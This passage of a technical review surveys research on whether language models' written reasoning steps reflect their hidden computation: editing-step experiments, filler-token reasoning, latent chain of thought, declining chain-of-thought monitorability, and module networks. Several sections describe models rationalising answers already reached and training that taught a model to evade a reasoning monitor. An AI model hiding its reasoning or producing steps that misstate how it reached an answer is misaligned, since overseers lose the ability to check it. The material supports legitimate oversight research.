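| ARC-Challenge science questions | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU exam questions | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores only slightly on most of these sets, but by 13 points on the exam questions. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the steps, the probability of the right answer fell more in these models than in matched models that could still see the question. Training also changed the steps. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed all the numbers in a long sum and then gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time and wrote each running total, though nobody had shown it that decomposition.

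This guarantees that the answer comes from the steps, but not that the steps show how the model found it. The passes that write the steps still have the question as input. On our small task, a network could compute the final 0 in a single pass, write "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20" to lead up to it, and then copy the 0 from its own text. That network would pass every test of dependence. Viteri and colleagues reply that on hard problems the network can't find the answer while reading the question. They also found that steps written by Llama help other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, which makes a secret code unlikely. Both points are reasonable, but the first doesn't cover easy problems, and steps that simply state the answer would help a weak model just as much.

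### Whether meaningless tokens can replace the steps

The rows of dots in the 2023 experiment did not help, but that model had not been trained to use them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use such dots. They gave a small Llama model (four layers, 34 million parameters) a list of digit pairs and asked whether any three pairs have first digits that add up to a multiple of 10 and second digits that do too. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because in the last three pairs the first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

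A written solution lists the sum of every two pairs, so the model only has to find a matching third. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of these solutions and examples with dots in their place, after which it reached 100% accuracy with only dots. Models that had to answer immediately did much worse on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

Pfau and colleagues describe how the dots can do this. At each dot, one layer adds two of the pairs, and the next layer checks for a third that completes the sum. The final token then checks whether any dot found one. No dot depends on another's result, so they can all be processed in parallel. Unlike a written "43", a dot doesn't return an intermediate result to the first layer, so dots can't replace steps that have to happen one after another.

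To learn to use the dots, the model needed what the researchers call dense supervision, which meant worked solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time. It did not learn from more natural solutions, where later steps depend on earlier results. Training on written steps seems to have taught the network to do those steps without writing them out. If it uses the method the researchers describe, each dot's hidden state should hold a known sum, and a probe might find it. The hidden computation could then be fairly legible, even though the text shows none of it.

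Ordinary models seem to benefit from the content of their written steps rather than their length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, June 2026) sampled many solutions to the same maths problems from 25 models. It paired each short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, so that the main difference was length. For 13 independently trained reasoning models on a set of harder problems, the longer solutions were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, practically no difference. When plans aren't matched, longer solutions appear to reduce accuracy because models write more when they are struggling.

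Length did help in a few cases, such as a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.9 points. To see why, Wang and Reid had a language model label the extra text without showing it which solutions were right. Better answers went with extra text that checked a result or substituted it back into the problem, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote short and long versions of solutions with the same calculations. The longer versions helped a little, usually by one to four points. On four sets of arithmetic problems, this gain was typically about three times as large when they replaced every number with a placeholder. Adding the same amount of filler without reasoning produced none of that gain.

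These results don't contradict the experiment with dots, because Pfau and colleagues showed what a network can learn with special training on a suitable task, while Wang and Reid measured what existing models do. Even the short solutions in Wang and Reid's pairs contained many tokens, so they may already have provided all the forward passes the models needed. The results are fairly good evidence that the tested models don't do hidden computation while producing meaningless text, but training could change that.

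### When editing a step changes how the model works

All the tests that edit the steps assume that the model treats an edited step as it would treat its own. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption can fail. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI reasoning model that can probably add three-digit numbers without writing anything.

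For 111 + 435, the written steps are "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next result became 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time.

Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases the model's answer was already fixed independently of the text. That conclusion seems too strong, because the edits left most of the text intact. If "541 + 5" is still in the written steps, the model can get 546 from them even if the final sum next to them is wrong.

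They also let the model continue after an edit, and read 60 of the results. In 73% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 10% it added an unnecessary step that brought the total back to the right number, and in 13% it reasoned from the error but still gave the correct answer. In the last two groups, the model seems to have been justifying an answer it had already found.

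In the most important experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unedited problems, then forced the same patterns on it while it read edited steps. For the second addition, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. When the forced patterns came from edited problems, it followed the edit only 14.7% of the time, so the increase did not come from merely fixing attention.

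The network seems to detect a number that doesn't fit and attend elsewhere. Edits to hidden states are also consistent with this explanation. They changed the result mostly when the researchers made them in layers 5 to 19, perhaps because the network could still detect the problem after earlier edits and had already computed its answer before later ones.

For this step, editing the text made the model look much less dependent on its steps than it normally is. Many of the low figures in this field are therefore weaker evidence, since an unchanged answer may mean that the model detected the edit. The finding comes mainly from one step of a simple task, and the effect was smaller for other steps. Forcing attention patterns is also an intervention, and it may disable a check that normally catches the model's own mistakes. The true dependence could be anywhere between 21% and 73%, depending on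 whether that check counts as part of the ordinary mechanism. An edit that changes the answer as predicted is still good evidence that the answer depends at least partly on the text.

### The dispute over whether written steps explain

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that written steps must meet to explain an answer. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 by finding the third side, 13, and adding all three to get 30.

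- Causal relevance: changing a step should change the conclusion. If the model writes 16 for the third side and still answers 30, the 16 was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion must come from the steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies the 32 without mentioning it, the other steps were not the reason for its answer.
- Completeness: the steps must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
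- Soundness: the reasoning must be correct by the standards of its field.

Inserted errors test the first condition, and planted hints test the second and third. A competent reader can check the fourth, soundness, just by reading the steps. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model may really have reasoned badly. The second statement seems right, since a model that adds wrongly and writes down the wrong sum it used has described its reasoning accurately.

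One paper argues that written steps alone are not enough to explain a model's answer, and that too many researchers assume they are. In its survey of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, which GPT-4o classified, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the steps accurately describe the model's computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava answered an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the written steps are unfaithful, though they don't claim that all written steps are faithful. In the 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous where people rely on the steps. Others object that on hard tasks the steps are a necessary part of the computation, and Barez and colleagues agree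 that this has to be judged task by task.

Another objection is that people rationalise too, so the standard may be unfairly high. Barez and colleagues answer that others can check an expert's account against documents, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

The two sides now disagree less about the evidence than about what to assume before anyone has tested a model. Zaman and Srivastava are right about what the hint test measures. But it makes little difference to a doctor reading a diagnosis whether the steps are unfaithful or merely omit what decided the answer. The burden of proof should therefore stay with those who offer the steps as an explanation.

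### What dependence on the text implies about hidden computation

If a model's answer changes to match every edit to its written steps, we know that the text carries information from one forward pass to the next. We still don't know what the model computes within each pass.

A model's answer can also come to depend more on its written steps without any change to the network, as happened when Radhakrishnan and colleagues moved subquestions into separate prompts. So if a model trained on human steps depends more on its text than one trained on answers, that is not by itself evidence that training reorganised its hidden computation. Viteri and colleagues did change the weights through training, but their reward, like the losses discussed earlier, is computed only from probabilities of text.

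The test is more informative about a model's internal computation when the answer doesn't depend on the written steps. A model that still answers correctly without them can do the whole task internally, so a researcher can look for the intermediate results within a single forward pass. If the model fails without them, the search is narrower, and the researcher only has to explain how the network gets from one written result to the next.

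*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of test. It corrupts individual steps in tasks such as arithmetic and logic, and tracks the hidden states at several depths as the model continues. On the small task, a researcher could use this approach to test whether changing the written 5 to 7 also changes a hidden product from 20 to 28, or whether the network reaches the new answer without representing a product.

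## Testing again after further training

All of these tests describe a network at one moment, but developers usually keep training it. After a model has learned from human steps, they may train it to answer without writing the steps, which saves time and computing power, or reward it for right answers. Neither kind of training has to grade the hidden states, so a network that held the sum of 2 and 3 in a known place may later hold it elsewhere or no longer compute it.

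### Removing the steps gradually

In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues proposed implicit chain of thought, a form of training that gradually removes the written steps. On the arithmetic task, a developer might first train a model on "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20, last digit 0". Once the model has learned that, the developer deletes "2 + 3 = 5" from the examples, so the model has to begin with "5 × 4 = 20". Later the developer deletes everything before the 0, and the model learns to answer in a single pass.

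Halfway through, the loss still requires the sum, because the model must output the 5 without first writing the addition. In the last stage the loss requires only the 0, so the model could switch to computing ac + bc or memorise the answers. From then on, the human steps can influence the model only through their earlier effect on its weights.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can keep the steps internally in one case. They used the kind of parity problem that Wies and colleagues studied, with the same written steps, which give the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. The transformer has one layer for each level of pairing.

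In the first stage of training, the text shows every step, and the first layer learns which two earlier values each step depends on. In the second stage, blanks replace the lowest level of steps. The first layer computes the missing parities in its hidden states at the blank positions, and the second layer learns to combine them. Each later stage blanks out another level. With 16 relevant bits, removing the 15 steps level by level takes four stages instead of 15. The number of training examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input, as it does when the model writes its steps.

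A person could read the resulting network easily. If bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Each layer averages the two values it attends to. A fixed function then turns the average into the product, giving 1 if the average is 1 or −1 (the bits match) and −1 if the average is 0 (the bits differ).

But Huang and colleagues built in much of this structure. A mask allows each step to attend only to lower levels, attention depends only on position, and the function that multiplies two bits never changes. Once a layer has learned its level, its gradients are close to zero, so later stages hardly alter it. The lower layers of an ordinary transformer have no such protection and can keep changing while the steps are removed from the text. In experiments with a multi-layer transformer, deeper layers did gradually take over the missing steps. The result shows that removing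 the steps can leave a human decomposition inside a network, but not how often this happens in a network designed for other purposes.

### Replacing the steps with vectors

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examined CODI, a form of latent reasoning that other researchers introduced in 2025. CODI trains one network to work in two modes. As a teacher, it writes the steps and the answer in text. As a student, it produces a fixed number of vectors (six in the main experiments) and then the answer. Each vector goes back into the network where a written token would normally go, so the student gets extra passes without writing anything readable.

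The loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + L_{\text{student}} + L_{\text{match}}$$

The first covers the teacher's steps and answer, and the second covers only the student's answer. The third is the distance between the two modes' hidden states just before the answer, which training reduces by moving the student's state toward the teacher's. Unlike the losses discussed earlier, this one includes a hidden state, but only at one position, after all the steps.

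The task comes from the work by Cabannes and colleagues on iteration heads. The network reads a list of numbers between 1 and 49, starts with $s_1 = x_1$ and updates the value with each new number:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \cdot x_t + 1 \bmod 50$$

For the list 7, 3, 4, the first update gives the intermediate result, 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The second gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39 as the answer. Liang and Pan mostly used a small transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer.

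### Short lists

With two updates, the network represented the intermediate result internally. A linear probe could read it from all six vectors with close to 100% accuracy, and the logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

Liang and Pan also ran what was in effect an interchange test. They paired lists that end in the same number but have different intermediate results, such as 7, 3, 4 and 5, 2, 4. The second list has an intermediate result of 11 and an answer of 45, so if a hidden state holds the intermediate result, copying that state from the second run into the first should change the answer from 39 to 45. Copying the state at the marker just before the six vectors produced the other list's answer in 90.1% of cases. The figure was 80.1% at the first vector, 71.5% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth.

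A probe can read 22 from the fifth vector, but changing it there barely affects the answer, probably because the network keeps several copies. When the researchers let the answer position attend to only one of the vectors, the network reached 97% accuracy with the second and 80% with the fourth. When they blocked all six vectors and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. A researcher who changed only a late copy would wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the intermediate result.

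The swap would also succeed at a location that held 7 and 3 separately. Lists such as 3, 7, 4 and 21, 1, 4 would help rule this out. They also have 22 as an intermediate value, so copying their states should leave the answer at 39.

Attention carries the last number in the list directly to the answer position, where the network combines it with the intermediate result. Liang and Pan call this a separate, near-direct route. A person would also wait until the final step to use that number, so this route isn't a bypass in the sense used so far.

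The network can already have 22 at the marker before the first vector, so it makes the first update while reading the question. On lists this short, the vectors therefore seem to carry a finished intermediate result more than they compute one. With three updates, more computation is left for the vectors. The first intermediate result appeared early in the sequence and the second near the end, in the order a person would compute them. Most runs showed both, but a few showed only the second.

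### Longer lists

On lists with four or more updates, including lists with 31, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. They varied the number of vectors from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from two to seven, but still couldn't reliably decode the earlier results. The network doesn't automatically use extra vectors to store more intermediate results.

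They attribute this to the task, which lets the network discard information about earlier numbers. Suppose the next number in the list is 10. Running values of 7 and 12 become 71 and 121, which both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. Ten different values (2, 7, 12 and so on up to 47) all lead to 21. Later steps don't depend on which of the ten the network had, so a rough summary of the earlier numbers is enough.

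If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no two values ever merge, so every earlier number matters until the end. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 now turns 7 into 30 and 12 into 39. In general, an update with the number $x$ merges $d$ values into one, where $d$ is the greatest common divisor of $x$ and the modulus. Of the 49 possible numbers, 29 merge values when the modulus is 50, and the chance that none of the last three does is only about 7%.

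These figures overstate how much earlier information the task discards. Of those 29 numbers, 20 merge values only in pairs. The first of these leaves only odd values, and a second merges no two odd values, so it discards nothing further. Larger losses need a multiple of 5, which comes up about once every five or six updates. A network that gets a long list right will therefore usually need some information from several updates back. That information may be present in a form that neither the probe nor the logit lens detected, or the network may get many long lists wrong.

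The accuracy figures suggest errors are a large part of it. Liang and Pan compared CODI with the same small transformer trained in two other ways, on lists of up to 32 numbers.

| Modulus | Trained to write its steps | Trained on answers only | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 43 (prime) | 29% | 5% | 9% |
| 46 | 94% | 6% | 17% |
| 48 | 100% | 46% | 91% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% | 44% |

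For prime moduli, even the last intermediate result disappeared from the vectors. The network's accuracy shows that it had hardly any method for solving these problems, so the disappearance isn't evidence that it had found a different one. A network that got lists of one and two numbers right and guessed the rest would score about 8.5%, which is almost exactly what CODI scored for all three primes tested.

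The table also shows that CODI does little better with the composite modulus 46 than with a prime modulus. The important difference therefore isn't strictly between prime and composite moduli. With modulus 46, about half of the possible numbers merge values, but all except one of those merge only pairs.

Liang and Pan therefore built a second task where they could control the merging directly. It has 50 possible values and eight fixed lookup tables, each of which turns the current value into the next one. Some tables merge values and others don't. With up to four updates, the network showed every step even when no table merged anything. With five updates, the outcome depended on the tables:

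- When every table merged values, all the intermediate results appeared in order.
- When only some did, the network kept mainly the last ones.
- When none did, the sequence broke down.

This complicates the idea that merging leads a network to skip steps, because the network showed the most steps where skipping should have been easiest. Difficulty seems to explain the pattern better, and Liang and Pan reach a similar view. The network carries out every step when the task is well within its capacity, keeps only the last steps when the task is harder but still forgiving, and fails when the task is hard and unforgiving. Finding human steps on easy problems therefore gives little assurance that a model uses them on hard ones.

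### What the written steps contributed

Liang and Pan then removed parts of the loss, using lists with 31 updates. The last intermediate result was still present without the term that matches the student's hidden state to the teacher's. When they also removed the teacher's loss, it was no longer reliably present. They conclude that the teacher's loss is the main cause, because the teacher and the student use the same weights and the teacher has to represent each step to write it.

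This is unusually direct evidence that training on written steps can change what a network's hidden states contain when it isn't writing. However, it concerns only one or two of 30 intermediate results, and the two networks may have differed in accuracy. The network trained without the teacher's loss may lack the last intermediate result because it hadn't learned the task.

On lists with five updates, a three-layer network trained only on answers showed every intermediate result, each at the position of the next number in the list, but a five-layer version showed almost none. Training on answers alone can therefore produce a more complete set of human steps than CODI does, but small changes to the network can make them disappear. In these experiments, the written steps made the last part of the computation more dependable but didn't preserve the whole decomposition.

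### Training the parts together for results

Ought expected training on outcomes to be the greatest threat to human decompositions. In a 2022 post, it argued that developers can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together for that measure. Even if the decomposition is meaningful at first, each part then changes in whatever way raises the overall score. Ought warned that this "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret any of them on its own.

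A system for the arithmetic task might consist of two networks, trained separately. The first adds a and b, so it turns 2 and 3 into 5. The second multiplies that sum by c and gives the last digit. If a developer then trains both together and rewards only the final digit, the first network could change what it passes on and the answer would still be right, as long as the second network adapts. The first could pass on 15 instead of 5, or use a code in which 8 stands for 5. It could also pass on 23, meaning "2 and 3", so that the second network does the addition.

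A change of code does not harm legibility once a researcher has learned the new one, but in the last version the networks no longer divide the work. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can keep a probe from before the joint training and apply it again afterwards. If the old probe fails but a newly trained one finds the sum, the sum may only have moved or changed its code, and a swap test can confirm that the second network still uses it. If the new probe can also recover 2 and 3 separately, the first network may have stopped adding. Because the new probe could be doing the addition itself, it needs the usual control for that.

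Ought described outcome-based training as an attractor because it expected strong pressure to tune the parts of most digital systems for overall results. One of its examples was WebGPT, a question-answering system that learned which web searches led to highly rated answers instead of imitating the searches people make. Ought also imagined a defence in which one part of a system would propose changes to the weights and another would reject any change that left a part without a clear role. It admitted that this would protect only individual systems and would require a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one. The removal tests described earlier seldom showed such a line inside a single network.

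The post contains no experiment, and its argument applies most directly to systems that start with separate parts. A single network that has learned to write human steps may have less structure for training on outcomes to destroy.

### Hidden states after reasoning fine-tuning

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, July 2026) compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions that developers had trained further for reasoning. The researchers concluded that the further training gives a model's hidden states a richer organisation. This looks like the opposite of what Ought predicted.

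Three of the four reasoning models were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 rather than with outcome rewards. The fourth was QwQ-32B, which the researchers compared with Qwen2.5-32B. The study is therefore at best an indirect test of what outcome rewards do.

The researchers let each model write solutions to maths and general knowledge problems and split them into sentences. They took the hidden state at the end of each sentence, from one layer, and compressed it to a shorter vector $z_t$. They then fitted a statistical model in which every sentence belongs to one of a few internal states, each with its own rule for what comes next:

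$$z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + \text{noise}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and a table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A model might be in one state while it sets up a problem and another while it calculates.

| Models (base → reasoning) | Effective number of states | Chance of staying in the same state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
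| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Harrasse and colleagues rely most on the last column, which rose in every pair. It measures how far the table of probabilities is from one where every next state is equally likely. But this distance can be calculated almost entirely from the other two columns. If a model usually stays in its current state and rarely moves to any particular other one, the distance is about the chance of staying minus 1/n, where n is the number of states. For Qwen 14B after training, that gives 0.77 − 1/5.8, or 0.60, compared with the reported 0.58. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of all eight reported figures. The last column is therefore very weak evidence of whether the states follow one another in a meaningful order.

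The remaining differences are that the two smaller Qwen models used about twice as many states after the training, while Llama and the 32-billion-parameter model stayed in each state somewhat longer. These differences held up in several checks. They persisted on problems that both versions of a model solved, and shuffling the sentences destroyed most of the pattern. In another experiment, the researchers nudged a base model's hidden states toward the transitions typical of its reasoning version. The base model then did better on hard problems it had consistently failed, so the states appear to have some connection to how well a model reasons.

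However, each model wrote its own solutions. A model that has learned from DeepSeek-R1 writes differently from its base version, and more varied text could produce more internal states even if the network hadn't changed. The researchers could test this by giving both versions the same solution to read and comparing their hidden states sentence by sentence.

### Whether these states match human steps

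Harrasse and colleagues did look for a connection with human categories. They defined a set of reasoning stages, had a language model assign one to each sentence in solutions to GSM8K problems, and compared the stages with the internal states in three of their models. Different states tended to go with different stages, which the researchers call functional specialisation.

Like the operations that Jeong and colleagues decoded, these stages indicate the kind of operation a sentence performs but not the number it reaches. The study also analyzes whole sentences, so if a human decomposition split "17 + 26 = 43, 43 × 4 = 172" into two subtasks, both would fall within a single state. The study therefore doesn't show that further training produced or preserved human steps in the sense of the five tests.

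Earlier work that Harrasse and colleagues review suggests a third possibility, that reasoning training leaves most of the model's machinery unchanged. Several of those studies found that this training mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce, or teaches it when to use abilities the base model already has. If so, any legible parts from earlier training may survive, along with any illegible ones. To find out, a researcher would have to identify the parts that do a subtask in the base model, continue training with outcome rewards, and run the same swap and removal tests at several points during that training.

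### Unwritten reasoning in current frontier models

Developers are also changing how much the most capable models depend on written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked, across the stages of training, how well a model reasons without writing any steps and how well it can control what its written steps contain. OpenAI uses both measures as rough indicators of how hard it will be to monitor a model by reading its steps.

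Models got better at reasoning without written steps as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved this reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written steps. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written steps as they become more intelligent.

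The cause in these results has little to do with human decompositions. A model that predicts text better can do more of its reasoning internally, whether or not anyone has trained it on steps. If a developer trains a model on human steps today and builds the next version on a better base model, the new version may therefore depend less on the text it writes, even if the step training was identical.

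draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. It also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. A value computed in an upper layer can then return to the lower layers without being written out.

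Looping could make the model's text less legible but its internal computation more legible. The model would have less need to write intermediate results. But the same weights would handle successive steps, so one adder could do both additions in ((a + b) · c) + d within a single pass. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers helped a small model combine facts in new ways, which suggests that looping may encourage reuse. The reuse test could show whether this happens in a large model.

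The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

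If models do more reasoning without writing it down, researchers have more hidden computation to test, but neither of OpenAI's two indicators measures whether that reasoning follows steps a person would recognise. A model could get better at unwritten reasoning by learning an orderly sequence of lookups or by learning thousands more small rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found.

Further training can also restore the link between a model's written steps and its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a final stage of training that rewards written steps for being informative about the model's own output, without using human labels or a monitor. For example, if a reader would give the model's eventual answer a probability of 25% after seeing only the question, and 100% after also reading the steps, the steps have supplied two bits of information. The paper tests this training on three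 models whose steps had become less useful for monitoring, for example because earlier training had shortened them or had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. In models whose steps had not been degraded, the steps also became more relevant to the final answer.

This reward also depends on what the text reveals about the output. A model could earn it by working out the answer internally and then writing steps that lead to it. After such training, a researcher would still need to run the swap tests on the hidden sum and the written sum to see which one the answer follows.

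## Giving the network named parts

The tests so far look for the part of a trained network that does a subtask. A developer can avoid this search by building the human decomposition into the architecture, with one part for adding and another for multiplying. Training still has to make each part perform the operation it is named for.

### Programs made of small networks

A neural module network turns a question or statement into a program and runs it. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

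`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Here "find" should pick out every dog in a picture, and "filter" should keep only the black ones. The statement is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. Parts such as "find" and "filter" are small trained networks, while simpler ones such as "equal" are fixed formulas. Every program that needs "find" uses the same weights for it, so the architecture already provides the separate parts and the reuse that other networks often lack.

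*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network's named parts do the jobs their names describe. In the image task, the network receives two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. The researchers converted crowd workers' decompositions from the Break dataset into programs for about 26,000 training sentences. The network received the correct program for each sentence, but the basic version learned only from whether its final answer was right.

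An object detector proposed 36 boxes per image, and the "find" part estimated the probability that each box contained, say, a dog. For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each part should select. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of a part's selected boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes that it selected. The best possible score was 0.89 instead of 1 because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

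| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1, all parts | F1, "find" | F1, "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No named parts | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Counting by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same, with context removed from inputs | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
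| The same, with pretrained parts instead | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The most accurate version with named parts was also the least faithful. Its counting part received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could recognise objects itself. In one picture, it correctly counted three objects even though "find" had given most boxes meaningless probabilities.

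A counter that only adds up the probabilities can't do this. It outputs three only if the earlier parts produce probabilities that add up to three. But it can also miscount, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count twice. The third kind of counter has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to ignore overlaps and unlikely boxes. It doesn't receive the visual features as input.

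### How "find" absorbed "filter"

The network can count black dogs correctly even if "find" returns only the black dogs and "filter" passes them all on, because the count depends only on the final set of boxes. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, the basic network correctly classified "All the dogs are black" as false, but "find" had missed one of the dogs because it was doing part of the filtering.

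"Find" can do this because the parts work on vectors from LXMERT, a large pretrained transformer that mixes information from the whole sentence and the images. In "red car", the vector for "car" may already include "red". For a sentence that mentioned both llamas and eating, "find" selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was looking for llamas that were eating. The researchers therefore blanked out every word that a part wasn't supposed to use. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later did something similar for written reasoning by putting each subquestion in its own prompt.

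The researchers pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which they could work out the correct boxes. They then trained on the main task using only the answers as supervision.

Even with both changes, F1 was only about half the ceiling, and it varied a lot between objects. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.47 when taken over examples, but only from 0.39 to 0.55 when taken over every use of a part.

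A perfect score would still leave much of the computation unexplained. "Find" is a single layer on top of LXMERT, so most of the computation for recognising a dog happens in a transformer with no named parts. A person could follow which boxes pass from "find" to "filter" to "count", but not how the network classifies a box as containing a dog.

### Supervising the parts in text questions

Subramanian and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on DROP, a dataset of questions about passages such as reports of American football games. Here the network also had to learn to write the programs. Each part spreads probability over the words of the passage, and people marked the spans it should select in 215 questions. If $p(s_i)$ is the total probability that a part gives to the words of span $s_i$, its score is

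$$-\sum_i \log p(s_i)$$

so lower is better. A part that should select one span scores 0.69 if it gives that span half of its probability, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

The network's overall score was 11.2 (lower is better) when it was trained with programs for some of the training questions but no labels for the parts' outputs. The researchers then used simple rules to generate labels for the parts that find numbers and dates. With these labels, the score improved to 6.5, and answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Parts without labels also improved, with "find" going from 13.7 to 7.6 and "filter" from 16.9 to 10.7.

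Faithfulness also depended on which parts the network had. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, "find" should select all the touchdowns and another part should pick the longest. Without that second part, "find" has to do both jobs. When the researchers removed the sorting and comparison parts, faithfulness was 8.4, worse than in the supervised network.

Another part tested, "extract-answer", goes directly from the passage to the answer. It helps with questions that the other parts can't express, but it is a bypass built in by the developer. When a program uses it, the other parts get no training from that question. In networks trained without example programs, removing "extract-answer" improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

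### Faithful parts and new kinds of question

If parts do their named jobs, one might expect the network to handle new combinations of those parts. In one experiment on DROP, the training questions involved maximums and "greater than", and the test questions involved minimums and "less than". Adding labels for the parts' outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

The programs in the three image tests were longer than those in training, used "filter" more times, or combined parts that never occurred together in training. More faithful networks did no better on any of these tests, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

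The large gain on DROP may come more from what the labels taught than from faithfulness. A network that has learned to find the right numbers in a passage can take their minimum as easily as their maximum. In the image task, even the best parts were often wrong, so longer programs had more chances for error. It seems unsafe to infer faithful parts from good generalisation, or good generalisation from faithful parts.

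Built-in structure can help when it matches the task. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025) compared ordinary networks with modular ones on simple tasks with known structure. Reusing modules made learning more efficient and improved generalisation, especially when data were scarce. Csordás and colleagues had found that ordinary networks tend to learn the same operation twice, so a developer who wants reuse may have to build it in.

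Other module networks have had similar problems. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of visual question answering, describes a module network for marking objects in images. The network's parts mostly did what their names suggested, but one ended up as a preprocessing step. The review also notes that the remedies have drawbacks, since restricted parts can learn less and supervised parts need more labels.

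### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is simpler. One network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, such as "red wing" and "hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird, and a second network predicts the species from that list. The concepts are the intermediate results of a human decomposition, and a person can correct the predicted values before the second network runs.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. The developer can train the two networks independently, with the second learning from the true concepts. In sequential training, the second learns from the first network's predictions. In joint training, both learn together from the loss

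$$L = \lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{answer}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the concepts.

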